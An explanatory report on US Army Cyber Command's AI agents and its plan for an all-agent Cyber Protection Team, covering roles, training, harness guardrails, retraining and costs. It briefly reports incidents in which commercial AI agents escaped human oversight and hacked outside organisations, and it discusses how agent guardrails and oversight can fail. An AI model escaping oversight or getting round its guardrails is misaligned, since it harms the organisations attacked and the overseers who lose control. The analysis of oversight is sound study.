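# US Army Cyber Command's AI agents and its plan for an all-agent Cyber Protection Team

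## What did Army Cyber Command announce in October 2026?

On October 12, 2026, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), said the command's Task Force Lexington had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents. ARCYBER is the headquarters that runs and defends the US Army's computer networks and attacks its adversaries' networks. A Cyber Protection Team is a military unit that searches a network for intruders, removes them and helps the network's owner secure it. Soldiers and civilian specialists ordinarily do this work. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model receives a goal and uses tools to take a series of actions to reach it. Task Force Lexington, a unit of about ten people, has been building these agents since April 2026.

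Eubank was speaking in Washington at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) gives the fullest account of the talk. The task force began with a handful of work roles, which are defined cyber jobs with their own training standards, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. It has since added others, including network analyst and analytic support, and Eubank now speaks of a whole team. Task force members had been training the agents and "having them do operations inside of a sandbox", a closed test environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems. People watch the agents, retrain them and let them into the Army's part of the Pentagon's network "over time".

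He presented all this as a cautious process in which the command starts each agent with tight guardrails, meaning limits on what it may see or do, and loosens them in steps as the agent improves. He said none of the agents "have strayed to this point". His remark followed several incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reported from the same appearance that a person must still be in the loop for all of the agents' work, though the command is considering which tasks they might one day do alone.

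### The command, its network and its four verbs

ARCYBER, activated in 2010 and headquartered at Fort Gordon, Georgia, is the Army's component of U.S. Cyber Command, which directs American military operations in cyberspace. According to U.S. Cyber Command's public introduction, *CYBER 101* (2022), ARCYBER has more than 16,500 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, and its tasks are to build, run and defend Army networks, conduct influence operations, and carry out cyber and electronic attacks. Eubank took command of ARCYBER on December 3, 2025, according to *Chief of Staff of the Army promotes new commander as Barrett retires* (Roman, 2025). Task Force Lexington, a very small part of the organisation, began work about four months later.

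The network is the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN), the Pentagon's worldwide network. Some recent accounts call it the DoWIN, after the name Department of War. The Army runs one portion of it. The DoD Cyber Defense Command leads operations, security and defence across the whole network, work that it says underpins every mission of the department. The command was called Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN until May 2025 (Mavica, 2026, *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command*). Eubank said in October that Task Force Lexington is sharing tools with the command. If the command adopts them, software from a ten-person Army unit could be used well beyond the Army.

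*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes civilian AI agents as programs, often using a large language model such as Anthropic's Claude, that book tickets or make purchases for their user without step-by-step direction. While a chatbot asked about a suspicious login would give an answer to read, an agent with the right tools could search the login records, pick out one computer that looks odd, inspect the programs running on it, and choose its next step from what it finds. The Army's own statements also use the abbreviation "SI" for "super intelligence", which *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) explains is the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence. "Agentic SI" in an Army press release therefore means ordinary AI agents.

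Eubank likes to sum up his command's work in four verbs: operate, secure, defend and attack. They follow separate official categories, which the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, sets out in *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025).

- To *operate* a network is to set it up, extend it and keep it running.
- To *secure* it is to close known weaknesses before any particular enemy appears. GAO calls this work "threat agnostic".
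- To *defend* it is to act against a threat that has broken through the security measures or is about to, for instance by closing a router port that an intruder is using, or by blocking malware that is sending signals out of the network.
- To *attack* is to act against an adversary's systems, in some cases with physical damage as the result.

GAO lists a fifth kind of action, exploitation, which belongs with attack under offensive operations. Eubank's list has no separate verb for it. A Cyber Protection Team works mostly under "defend" and partly under "secure", so the October announcement was chiefly about defence. But Ceder reports that ARCYBER uses AI for all four actions on Eubank's list. Mavica describes the Cyber Defense Command's mission as covering only the first three.

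### From April to December 2026

The public history of the project is short.

- **April 2026.** ARCYBER sets up Task Force Lexington and says nothing about it in public. At the end of the month, after an exercise with technology companies on AI and network defence, Eubank tells reporters that the agentic AI his command had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today", as quoted in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).
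- **August 19.** Eubank reveals the task force at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia.
- **October 12.** He tells the AUSA meeting about the all-agent team.
- **October 19.** Ceder publishes further remarks from the AUSA talk. On the same day Biddle reports on documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an ARCYBER programme for agents that attack.
- **October 28.** Harper reports that the Army has picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for Project Griffin, a separate $2.6 million pilot in automated network defence.

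There is no sign of a later public statement by Eubank about the team. In early December, the October 12 story was still at the top of *Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank*, DefenseScoop's running list of its articles about him.

### What "mapped out" claims

Only "mapped out" is a direct quote from Eubank. The rest of the sentence, including "entire" and "composed of agents", is the reporter's paraphrase. On its own, "mapped out" describes a plan in which the task force has gone through the jobs on a Cyber Protection Team and worked out an agent for each. But Eubank then said his people had built the agents, were training them and had them operating in a sandbox, so trained agents exist for at least some of the jobs. It is unclear whether they exist for all of them, because "those" in "built those out" could mean every role on the team or just the ones he had been talking about.

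A fielded unit needs more than a design and trained agents. According to GAO, the Army's teams in the Cyber Mission Force, which carries out U.S. Cyber Command's main operations, belong to battalions that report to a Cyber Protection Brigade or a Military Intelligence Brigade. A working team also has a mission and permission to enter a network. Eubank did not name a battalion, a mission or a date for the agent team, or say how many agents are in it.

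It is also unclear whether the agents have ever worked together. A protection team is useful because its members share findings. When one analyst sees an odd traffic pattern, for example, another can check a particular machine. An agent can do well in its own role and still hand over its results badly or act on another agent's mistake. Lawrence says people check an agent's work and retrain it, and then the "human-machine pair" moves to the next task. That sounds more like one agent working with one person than a team of agents, although it may only be how the training starts.

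As Eubank has described the plan so far, agents would fill the analysts' roles and people would supervise them. He said at the August conference that people remained responsible for all risk, and in October that a person was still in the loop for everything.

### In a sandbox, or already on the network?

The August and October accounts are hard to reconcile. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the command already had 17 "agentic mission elements" in August (a mission element is a smaller group within a cyber team that carries out one task), along with cyber protection mission elements that "scour the DODIN every day". That describes daily work on a live network. In October, Eubank described agents that operate in a sandbox and enter the Army's network gradually.

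The difference between a sandbox and the live network matters when judging how far along the project is. A mistake in a sandbox wastes some time and provides a lesson, but the same mistake on the live network could disconnect a headquarters or delete the traces of a real intruder.

The August sentence may be part of the trouble. Its words about scouring the network are a loose paraphrase, which could mean that the agentic elements search every day or that the protection elements do, and the protection elements might be groups of people. AFCEA, the association that runs the conference, published a second account of the same panel, *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. It describes an agentic red team (agents that play the attacker in tests) and 17 agentic mission elements, "along with" protection team elements, but doesn't mention daily searches. It does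 quote Eubank using the phrase "each and every day", but about his staff's meetings on guardrails and about people being "in and on the loop". A reporter working quickly could have attached that phrase to the network searches.

Other coverage also suggests that the agents are doing live work. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*, which summarizes reporting by the trade outlet Breaking Defense, describes the agents as already in use for "network hunting" and for managing cybersecurity risk in daily operations. AFCEA quotes Eubank as saying that agents "get set on a mission with a human watching". Lawrence's October article opens by stating that the command is now allowing agents to work in the Army's part of the DODIN, and it mentions the sandbox a few paragraphs later.

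The simplest way to reconcile these statements is that they concern different agents. The 17 elements reported in August would be an earlier, narrower group that had already gained access to the network, while the sandbox would hold the newer roles that complete the Cyber Protection Team. This fits Eubank's description of guardrails that come off as agents learn, and his general theme of expansion. It would also mean that the all-agent team is less advanced than the August story might suggest.

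Another reading is that the sandbox is a stage every agent passes through. In that case, Eubank was describing the whole process in October, from training to live work, and different agents were at different points in it.

A third possibility is that the agents search copies of the DODIN's records in a closed environment. Analysts often hunt for intruders in records such as connection and login logs, so an agent with copies of them could search real DODIN data every day without being able to change anything on the network. Both statements would then be true of the same agents at the same time. Eubank has said nothing that points to this arrangement in particular, but it would be sensible for a command that worries about what its agents might do.

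ARCYBER has not confirmed any of these readings. The first seems the most likely, if only because it requires the fewest assumptions. To settle the question, ARCYBER would have to say which agents have accounts on live systems and whether those accounts let them change settings or only read data.

### How much evidence there is

Almost everything public about the agent team traces back to Eubank, who spoke about Task Force Lexington's agents on a conference panel in August, in a short interview on the sidelines of that conference, and on stage in October. The Army also issued a press release about the August conference. The passages in Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* repeat in official language his points that agents work under supervision, produce results and learn from their mistakes. They contain no measurements.

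Besides the 17 mission elements, the public figures concern speed. Eubank said the task force created and trained its agents in about 45 days. Ceder reports Eubank's claim that an agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Eubank did not describe the work or say who checked the result. ARCYBER has not published test scores, error rates or an account of what the agents have found or missed. Eubank's statement that "none have strayed" is also hard to assess because he did not say what would count as straying or how his staff would notice it.

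A military command has ordinary reasons to keep such results private, since an adversary would like to know which intrusions the agents fail to catch. But many people in the audience at TechNet Augusta represented companies that sell to the Army, and a general speaking to them has an incentive to show that his command is moving fast. More documents exist for related Army projects, including a public solicitation for Project Griffin and contractor documents for ECHOTRIBBLE. There is so far no comparable public document for the all-agent Cyber Protection Team.

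## What does a Cyber Protection Team do, and which of its jobs would agents take?

A Cyber Protection Team is a group of specialists who join the staff of a military network for a short time to deal with a particular threat. The network's own staff handle its everyday security. C4ISRNET's *A peek inside Army cyber protection teams* quotes Paul Nakasone, who led ARCYBER in 2017, telling reporters that protection teams differ from ordinary network staff because they "hunt for adversaries".

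*Optimizing Cyber Protection Team (CPT) Operations* (Wleklinski, Logan et al., 2025) lists the four functions that U.S. Cyber Command's doctrine gives a team. The team hunts for intruders, removes them, assesses the network's security, and "enables" hardening, which means closing weaknesses so that the same attack fails next time. The team mostly recommends these changes, and the network's owner makes them. One participant in a defensive exercise told C4ISRNET that an owner would never hand a visiting team "the keys to the kingdom". Another participant didn't want that access, because the team eventually has to leave.

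### How big a team is, and how many there are

A full Army team has 39 members. According to a recruiting sheet from the Western Cyber Protection Center, an Army Reserve unit in California, they are divided into a headquarters of four, three squads of nine and a support element of eight. A lieutenant colonel leads the team and a major leads each squad. The layout has varied. In 2017, an Army team leader described two interchangeable mission elements and a support element, which could go on separate missions.

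Eubank reported 17 "agentic mission elements" in August. If each is equivalent to a human squad or mission element, the 17 would match the field strength of roughly six to nine teams, based on these figures. Eubank has not said how many agents an element contains, so this comparison may overstate their strength.

Protection teams are part of the Cyber Mission Force, which the Pentagon began building in 2012 and which has 133 teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023). Other teams in the force carry out attacks or support regional commanders. In early 2025, GAO counted 1,555 people in 62 Army teams of all types, an average of 25 per team. Because the count covers only filled positions and combines several types of team, the average does not show how far the protection teams fall short of 39 people.

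Published counts of the Army's protection teams are old. An early AFCEA account of the Cyber Protection Brigade, the teams' parent unit, lists 20 active-duty teams and ten more planned in each of the National Guard and the Army Reserve. The Reserve has since started to reorganise its part, and activated a new cyber battalion in California in April 2026, according to *New cyber battalion bolsters Army Reserve's digital defense* (Thomas, 2026).

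### From request to report

Wleklinski and colleagues describe six steps in a mission, each of which has to finish before the next begins:

1. Intelligence about a threat, a campaign plan or the discovery of malicious activity triggers the mission, and planners set its objectives.
2. Planners survey the site, map the network, work out which parts of it matter most and study the likely adversary.
3. The team drafts a plan, and commanders assign people and equipment.
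4. A higher headquarters publishes the orders.
5. The team finishes its own plan, gets access to the network, carries out the mission and delivers its findings.
6. The planning staff judge whether the mission met its objectives.

The researchers broke these steps down into 126 tasks and 23 required products, such as a threat assessment, but considered only eight of the products essential. Four parties share the work: the team, its controlling headquarters, the command that receives the help, and the intelligence agencies. The researchers calculated that a mission would take 28 days if everyone were available and nothing were done twice. They assumed a day or two for each task and did not time any real missions. In an emergency, a team may well skip some tasks. The National Guard says its full-time 169th team can assemble within four hours.

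In this model, though, the search for the intruder takes place within the fifth step, so agents that searched faster would shorten only that step. Even if they did all the searching in an hour, the team would still have to wait for its orders and for access to the network. To shorten the rest of the process, the Army would have to use AI in planning as well, or drop some of the steps.

### The roles named for agents

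Eubank and the reporters who covered his talks have named six kinds of agent. The Pentagon defines most of the corresponding human roles on the DoD Cyber Exchange, its public site for cyber workforce standards. Army notices on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, add details about protection team work. *Analytic Support Officers* (Szewczyk and Ehrnstein, 2025), by two captains from the Cyber Protection Brigade, describes the analytic support officer's job.

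| Role | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Network analyst | Recorded traffic, sensor data, network diagrams | A picture of normal traffic, reports of anything odd, detection rules, advice on hardening |
| Host analyst | Individual computers: their settings, running services, files and permissions | Findings about what happened on a machine |
| Analytic support officer | Very large collections of traffic records and computer logs | Statistical and machine-learning models that pick out faint signs of an intruder |
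| Data engineer | Raw records from many devices | Data pipelines, which deliver the records in a form that others can search |
| Exploitation analyst | Intelligence and technical data about a target network | Ways into that network |
| Developer | Requests for software | New tools and scripts |

Unlike the other roles, the exploitation analyst does work for the attacking side. The DoD Cyber Exchange's *Exploitation Analyst*, the Pentagon's full description of the role, covers penetrating "targeted networks" and lists skills that include choosing an implant, which is software that an attacker leaves on a victim's computer. A protection team could use such an agent to imitate an intruder and test whether its repairs hold, which network analysts on Army teams already do. Or Task Force Lexington may have been building agents for attack as well as defence from the start. Eubank named the role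 but did not say which he meant.

The Pentagon defines a network technician as someone who helps a Cyber Protection Team understand a network's infrastructure and set the scope of its mission. Public descriptions of the agent team have not included this role, but it may be one of the "other roles" Lawrence mentions.

People take about a year to qualify. According to the Western Cyber Protection Center, an enlisted soldier starts with a 44-week course and an officer with a 37-week one. Both then do nine weeks of intermediate training and six to eight weeks on how a squad works. The Army has since cut some of this training. U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Agreements streamline work role qualifications for Army cyber warriors* (2025) explains that enlisted soldiers' initial course has counted towards qualification as a host or network analyst since October 2024. A civilian network analyst has nine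 months to meet the basic requirements and twelve to meet the rest. The analyst must also complete a job qualification record, a checklist of tasks for the role, and agents are given such a record too.

The Army also certifies whole teams. At the 2026 Cyber Fortress exercise, it recertified protection teams from the California and Ohio National Guards, according to the Virginia National Guard. Eubank has described how individual agents qualify but has not mentioned a test for a group of agents.

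### An intrusion at an Army base

Suppose the staff who run an Army base's network notice that a server in the supply office sends a small burst of data to an unfamiliar address every night. The tasks in this invented example come from the role descriptions above.

A commander first has to decide that the server matters enough to call in a team. Agents could then draft a network map from existing diagrams and list the groups most likely to be behind the intrusion. People would set the objective and sign the orders.

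Next, someone may have to travel. Army teams bring their own kit of servers, sensors and storage, which they connect to the network they inspect. The Army warns applicants for network analyst jobs that they may spend up to 30% of the year away. Agents could run on the kit, but a person has to carry it to the base and plug it in. Team members can do some work remotely, and agents would fit most easily into missions where the base already sends its records to a central store.

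The *data engineer* has to make the records usable. The firewall's clock might be four minutes ahead of the server's, and the two might list users under different names. An agent could write and test the program that converts the records. A person should still check that no records are missing, because a gap in a log can look the same as a period with no activity.

The *network analyst* compares the nightly bursts with earlier traffic and finds that they began three weeks ago and that a second computer once contacted the same address. An agent could finish this comparison well before a person had read the first day's traffic. But it might not know that the base installed new backup software three weeks ago. Human teams rely on local administrators to tell them what is normal, and an agent would need access to those administrators or to good notes from them.

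The *host analyst* examines both computers and finds a program posing as an update tool, along with the administrator account that installed it. An agent could read the files and settings. Copying a running server's memory might disrupt the supply office, so the owner should agree before an agent does it.

The *analytic support officer* uses these clues to search every computer on the base, and the *developer* writes a tool to decode the program's files. Most of this is work with data and code, which an agent could do with a person checking the results.

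The commander and the official who formally accepts the risk of running the system must then decide whether to disconnect the server now or keep watching, a choice that can't be made from the data alone. If the base disconnects the server tonight, the intruder loses access but shipments stop. Watching for another few days may reveal more of the intruder's hiding places, but more data will leave the base. Agents could lay out these options, and the owner's staff would make the change once the decision is made.

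Afterwards, if the owner allows it, an agent in the *exploitation analyst* or network analyst role could repeat the intruder's steps to see whether they still work. Other agents could draft the report, and the team leader would sign it and answer the owner's questions.

In this example, the agents do most of the reading, searching and drafting. If people keep the four headquarters posts and lead the three squads, agents could fill at most 32 of the 39 places. The number would be lower on missions that involve travel or need experienced people to check the agents' findings.

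### AI on a human team

The closest public example of a protection team working with AI is a training exercise by the Army's 179th Cyber Protection Team. Hull (2026), in *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training*, describes soldiers practising defending systems that support troop deployments, aviation, logistics and medical care. They used AI tools, including Google's Gemini, to break down planning problems, organise technical data and write risk management and mission defence plans faster. Soldiers checked everything the tools produced, and commanders made the decisions.

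The soldiers used AI as an assistant, mainly for planning, which is far from a team of agents. Hull does not describe the AI searching a network by itself, and he gives no figures for the time saved or the mistakes that soldiers caught. But planning takes up much of the 28 days in Wleklinski and colleagues' model, so an assistant might shorten a mission more than a faster search would.

ARCYBER has also given its analysts AI tools for the search. *Speed as a Weapon*, published in June 2026 by DVIDS, the military's media service, describes NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, software that lets soldiers query large collections of network data in ordinary language. One official said that it "empowers one analyst to act as many". Analysts still do the job with these tools, but in an agent team, software would do it and people would supervise.

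### The staffing case

Eubank told DefenseScoop in August that "we have to augment our workforce" and that creating and training agents was the fastest and best way to do it. There is good evidence of a staff shortage, but little of it is both recent and specific to protection teams.

GAO found in 2019 that many of the 133 Cyber Mission Force teams no longer had all their trained people as of November 2018, and so fell below U.S. Cyber Command's readiness standards. The teams had earlier reported that they were fully operational. A former officer of the Cyber Protection Brigade has since complained of a "worrying shortage of competent network analysts" and too few data scientists in the Army (Szewczyk (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cyber Education*). Mark Gorak, a Pentagon official responsible for the cyber workforce, said in November 2026 that the workforce was 24,000 people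 short out of about 240,000 (Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). That figure covers the whole department, and most of those people would never serve on a protection team.

The military also struggles to keep the people it trains. The Department of War admits in its public summary of CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan to rebuild the cyber force, that skilled operators might spend three years in an important cyber post and then have to move to an unrelated one. Many left for better-paid private jobs instead. The plan offers longer cyber careers, more specialised training and extra pay for expertise.

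The new pay scheme nearly made things worse by cutting some troops' pay by $100 to $1,000 a month. It took effect on October 1, 2026, and replaced the individual services' older bonuses. At the last minute, the Pentagon let those troops receive the higher of the old and new amounts until September 30, 2027, according to *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (Lawrence, 2026). The Pentagon says that many people will earn more, and that over 21% of the Cyber Mission Force has gained higher qualifications since it announced the scheme in June.

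The pay scheme rewards five work roles, including host analyst, network analyst and exploitation analyst. A fourth, capabilities developer, may be the same as Eubank's "developer". So the Army is building agents for several of the jobs in which it is trying hardest to keep people. Compared with the Army's old bonuses, the scheme would have paid less to soldiers at the basic and senior levels, which are below the top level, "master", in nearly all five roles. No official has linked the pay scheme to the agents, but both would make routine skills less valuable and deep expertise more valuable.

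As long as a person has to be in the loop for all of an agent's work, every new agent gives someone more to check. Agents will therefore ease the shortage only if checking takes much less time than doing the work, and ARCYBER has not published figures on this. Eubank also argues, in the Army press release carried by Southwest Ledger, that people alone cannot find and respond to every weakness fast enough, which would be true even of a fully staffed force.

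### Would agents replace people?

ARCYBER's leaders want their workforce to know that agents will not replace them, according to AFCEA. The command planned a "rigorous" training event for September 2026 to teach its staff what AI can and can't do for them. Gorak said AI will become a required part of training for every cybersecurity role across the Pentagon.

The assurance is believable in the short run, because a force with too many vacancies can add many agents before anyone loses a job. In the example of the Army base, a lot of work would remain for people. The Army has also advertised for human network analysts, at entry level and above.

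The assurance is weaker for people who have not joined yet. Eubank said in October that the command treats each agent like a human operator, "so they are basic", which probably refers to the lowest of the three skill levels. Entry-level network analysts help monitor devices and spot technical anomalies, and agents could take over much of that work. If they do, the Army may decide it needs fewer beginners, even if it dismisses no analysts.

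That would create a problem for the plan, because the people who supervise agents have to recognise bad findings, and analysts have usually learned to do this by working through ordinary cases themselves. The Army could keep giving beginners some of those cases, but it would lose some of the speed it wants from agents. Eubank says agents will augment the workforce, and the Army's future budgets will be a better test of that than its statements. Keeping 39 human places on each team after fielding agents would mean the Army was augmenting its workforce, while cutting places, especially junior ones, would mean agents had replaced people.

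## How are the agents built and trained?

Task Force Lexington builds and trains ARCYBER's agents. It also takes requests for AI help from the rest of the command, including small jobs such as drafting situation reports. In August 2026 it had eight to ten civilians and service members, led by a lieutenant colonel due for promotion. By October, Lawrence gave the leader's rank as colonel.

The idea for a separate unit came from a trip to the West Coast. Eubank told DefenseScoop that members of his command met "a bunch of really smart folks" there, whom he did not name, and concluded that they needed a small group that worked only on AI. More recently, he sent the task force to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office for working with technology companies, where senior engineers gave it technical training.

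The task force needed 45 days to create and train its agents, compared with 44 weeks for a soldier's first course. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a soldier may start with little technical knowledge, while an agent starts with a model already trained on a vast amount of text and code. Ten people could hardly have trained a capable language model from scratch in 45 days, so they almost certainly built software around an existing one.

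Eubank has not said which tools the task force is sharing with the DoD Cyber Defense Command. A program that tidies up log files would be easy to reuse, but a trained agent would be harder, because the command has different data and rules and would need to test the agent again.

### The software around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. Programmers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Eubank told the August conference that the task force develops harnesses as well as agents.

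Suppose an agent has to find out who logged in to a server last night. The harness sends the model this goal, some standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model requests a search of the server's login records. The harness checks that the agent may see those records, runs the search and returns the results. The model then requests another action or writes up its findings. One investigation may take dozens of these rounds.

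Programmers can put a guardrail in the instructions, such as telling the model never to change a firewall setting, but the model may overlook or misinterpret it. They can also put the limit in the harness or in the permissions of the agent's account, so that any request to change the firewall fails. Eubank says his staff base the guardrails on what people have learned from running, defending and attacking networks, but he has not said where in the software they put them.

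Another Army cyber unit ran into the weakness of written instructions when it built an AI system for operators to practise attacking. Lieutenant Tadeusz Sikorski describes the project in The BYTE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade's magazine. Hardware that the Army connects to a top-secret network has to stay there, so expensive AI chips are a risky purchase, and the builders ran a small open-source model on ordinary processors instead. Sikorski writes that such models often lose context and don't reliably follow their standing instructions.

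The project's AI lead got the system working by giving the model only two tools and making the software check each use of them. The check was deliberately easy to beat, as the operator only had to say "please". Operators had just one day to attack because the system would not have lasted much longer. The system was a practice target, not a defender, but anyone who builds agents on small models is likely to need to give them a similarly narrow job and put firm checks outside the model.

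### From work role to live mission

Eubank has not described the whole training process in one place. His remarks in August and October, and the reports of them, fit together roughly as follows:

1. The task force gives the agent a work role that a person could also hold, such as host analyst.
2. The agent trains against the job qualification record for that role. According to TechRadar, it needs approval on this record before it can go on a mission.
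3. It practises in a sandbox.
4. It carries out a mission while a person watches. Ceder reports that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily.
5. When it makes a mistake, people show it the right way to do the task.
6. It retrains and goes back to work. If it does well, the command loosens its guardrails, and a governance board decides whether it may do a task unsupervised.

The order of the second and third steps is a guess, because Eubank mentioned the qualification record in August and the sandbox in October. An agent might well do its qualification tasks inside the sandbox.

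Using existing work roles is practical because the Army already has a list of tasks for each role and people who can judge whether someone has done them properly. A supervisor who is a host analyst also knows what a host analyst agent should be doing. But a role only describes what an agent should do and can't by itself prevent it from doing something else, so Eubank went too far when he told the conference that because every agent trains in a work role, "there's no rogue things going on here".

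Eubank also says that agents train to the same standard as people, but a checklist written for people may not test an agent thoroughly enough. An examiner can reasonably expect a soldier who interprets three traffic recordings correctly to manage a fourth, but an AI model that passes the same three might fail the fourth because of an unfamiliar date format. The Army could address this by testing agents on far more cases than it could give a person, such as a thousand recorded intrusions. Eubank has not said how many cases an agent must get right, or whether the agents' checklist leaves out physical tasks, such as setting up equipment at a base.

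### What "retrains itself" could mean

AFCEA quotes Eubank as saying in August that people teach an agent the right way after a mistake, and then "it goes back in and retrains itself". He probably meant that a person supplies the correction and the agent's software takes it in, not that the agent retrains without human involvement, since he said in October that people retrain the agents. The Army's press release, quoted by Southwest Ledger, also describes a feedback loop that feeds evaluations of the agents' performance into later training.

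The Army has not disclosed how the software does this. The three common methods have different consequences for an agent that has already qualified. For example, an agent in the network analyst role might report a base's nightly backup as stolen data until an analyst tells it the transfer was normal.

The task force could *change the instructions or the harness*. For example, it might instruct the agent to check the backup schedule before reporting a large transfer at night, and add a tool for looking up the schedule. The model stays the same, and anyone can read the change and undo it. But the new instruction could cause the agent to miss an intruder who copies files during the backup. Earlier test results would still be good evidence about unrelated tasks, such as drawing a network map, but the task force should repeat every test that involves large transfers.

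The agent could instead *store a lesson*. After the correction, it would write a note that this base runs backups at 2 a.m., and the harness would show the model this note when a similar case came up. Of the three methods, this is the closest to an agent that "retrains itself". However, two copies of an agent that qualified on the same day could behave differently a month later because they had collected different notes. The qualification would cover the agent only without those notes. People would have to read the notes or test the agent with its current memory to know what they were supervising.

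Finally, the task force could *train the model further* on corrected examples, which changes the numbers inside the model that produce its answers. This could teach the agent to recognise backups in general rather than only the one at this base. But training on one task can make a model worse at others, and nobody can tell which tasks by reading the changed numbers. If the host analyst agents used the same model, they would change too. Old qualifications would then be weak evidence of what any of the agents can do, so all of them should take their tests again.

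The task force may use more than one of these methods. Its small size, quick start and work on harnesses suggest that it relies mostly on instructions and stored lessons, which need little computing power and take effect at once. Further training needs more computing power and carefully chosen examples. It also requires a model the Army can alter, and openly available models are easier to alter than those a company keeps on its own servers.

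With any of these methods, the Army can copy a correction to many agents at once, which it can't do with people. This could become one of the main advantages of an agent team, but a wrong correction would spread just as fast. The sensible precaution is to run each changed agent through a fixed set of test cases before it returns to the network. Eubank has not said whether a retrained agent has to pass its job qualification record again.

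### Why the command avoids frontier models

Eubank told DefenseScoop in August that ARCYBER has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable models from large AI companies. He wanted to show that his command could do this work without the larger companies, although it still has support from industry. He also cited the cost of tokens (the units of text by which companies usually charge for AI) and a lack of AI governance.

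It isn't clear what he meant by governance. It sounds more like controlling how much AI his own people use than setting rules for AI companies, because he added that without it "we're going to price ourselves out of business". If every analyst can start agents that work all night, someone has to decide which jobs are worth the money.

Eubank also said "we're never going to have" enough computing power. This is a better argument for using small models than for avoiding commercial ones, because a company that sells access to its model also supplies the computers, which a command running its own model would have to find itself.

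If the Army keeps its own copy of a model, it decides when the model changes, which is an advantage for training that he did not mention. A company can update or withdraw a model whenever it chooses, and an agent built on that model might then behave differently from the one that passed its tests.

Eubank has not named the models the agents use. They could be openly available models running on military computers or models from smaller companies. U.S. Cyber Command's first AI officer wants flexibility in choosing models, including ones developed outside the United States, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

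The decision is the command's own. The rest of the military uses frontier models freely. DefenseScoop reported in January 2026 that the Army's Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace offered more than 23 approved models from industry. At the end of August, less than two weeks after Eubank's remarks, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a department-wide portal that already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Soldiers on the 179th Cyber Protection Team used Gemini in their planning exercise. So a human analyst might be able to consult a stronger model than the one inside the agent they supervise.

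### Project Gatekeeper

In October, the Army announced a plan to add frontier AI models to Project Gatekeeper, which checks software that companies want to sell to the Army. Normally a product needs an "authority to operate", a formal permission to run on a military network, and getting one can take months. With Gatekeeper, which went live on October 23, a company submits its code to an Army platform that tests it in close to real time. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army wants the models to strengthen the existing security tools, combine those tools' reports and help decide which flaws to fix first.

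Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said on November 20 that the Army will start with OpenAI, probably in the next quarter, and later open the system to other providers (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). Chiulli wants to use the models only where ordinary scanning tools fall short. He will encourage companies to bring their own API keys, the codes that link AI use to a customer's account. The companies would then pay for the checks, and only they would see the logs about their code.

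None of this reverses Eubank's decision. Gatekeeper belongs to a different office, runs on the commercial internet and examines companies' code, while ARCYBER's agents work with records from the Army's network. Neither Mitchell nor Harper reports any plan to connect the two. Chiulli's remarks show that the Army is willing to use frontier models for security work and that, like Eubank, he worries about the cost.

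Gatekeeper could still affect the agents indirectly. Code that passes moves into a secure Army environment for sensitive data, so the task force might get new commercial tools sooner. Chiulli also plans to ask companies for different harnesses for checking code, some of which might be useful to ARCYBER.

### What a day of reading logs might cost

The Army has not published its token use or the prices it pays, so any estimate of the bill rests on assumptions. The Army's Network Enterprise Technology Command, which runs much of the Army's network, faces 1.2 million cyber attacks a day, according to AFCEA. That figure helps in estimating token use, though most of the attacks are probably automated attempts that firewalls block.

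Suppose each attack leaves ten log entries of 100 tokens each, or 1,000 tokens, and a company charges $1 per million tokens its model reads. The price is a round number for illustration, not any company's actual price. At $5 per million, every bill below would be five times as large.

An agent that investigates an attack has to read more than the original 1,000 tokens. Suppose it takes ten steps, and each step after the first adds another 1,000 tokens of search results. At every step, the harness sends the model everything gathered so far, so the model reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000 tokens per attack.

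| What the agents do each day | Tokens read | Bill at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log entries for every attack once | 1.2 billion | $1,200 |
| Investigate every attack in ten steps | 66 billion | $66,000 |
| Investigate 1% of attacks in ten steps | 660 million | $660 |

These sums don't include the text the model writes, which companies usually charge more for, or the discounts many of them give for text a model has read before. Longer investigations would raise the cost steeply. With twenty steps instead of ten, the model would read 210,000 tokens per attack, nearly four times as many.

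Reading the log entries is affordable, but a full investigation of every attack would cost about $24 million a year. At that rate, ARCYBER would spend the equivalent of Project Griffin's $2.6 million budget in less than six weeks. Using cheap, conventional software to pick out the 1% of attacks that deserve an agent's attention saves money, but the software could discard an important attack.

If the Army runs a model on its own computers, it doesn't pay per token, but it needs enough machines for the work. A server that could process 10,000 tokens a second would handle 864 million a day, enough to investigate 1% of the attacks in this example. Investigating all of them would take 77 such servers.

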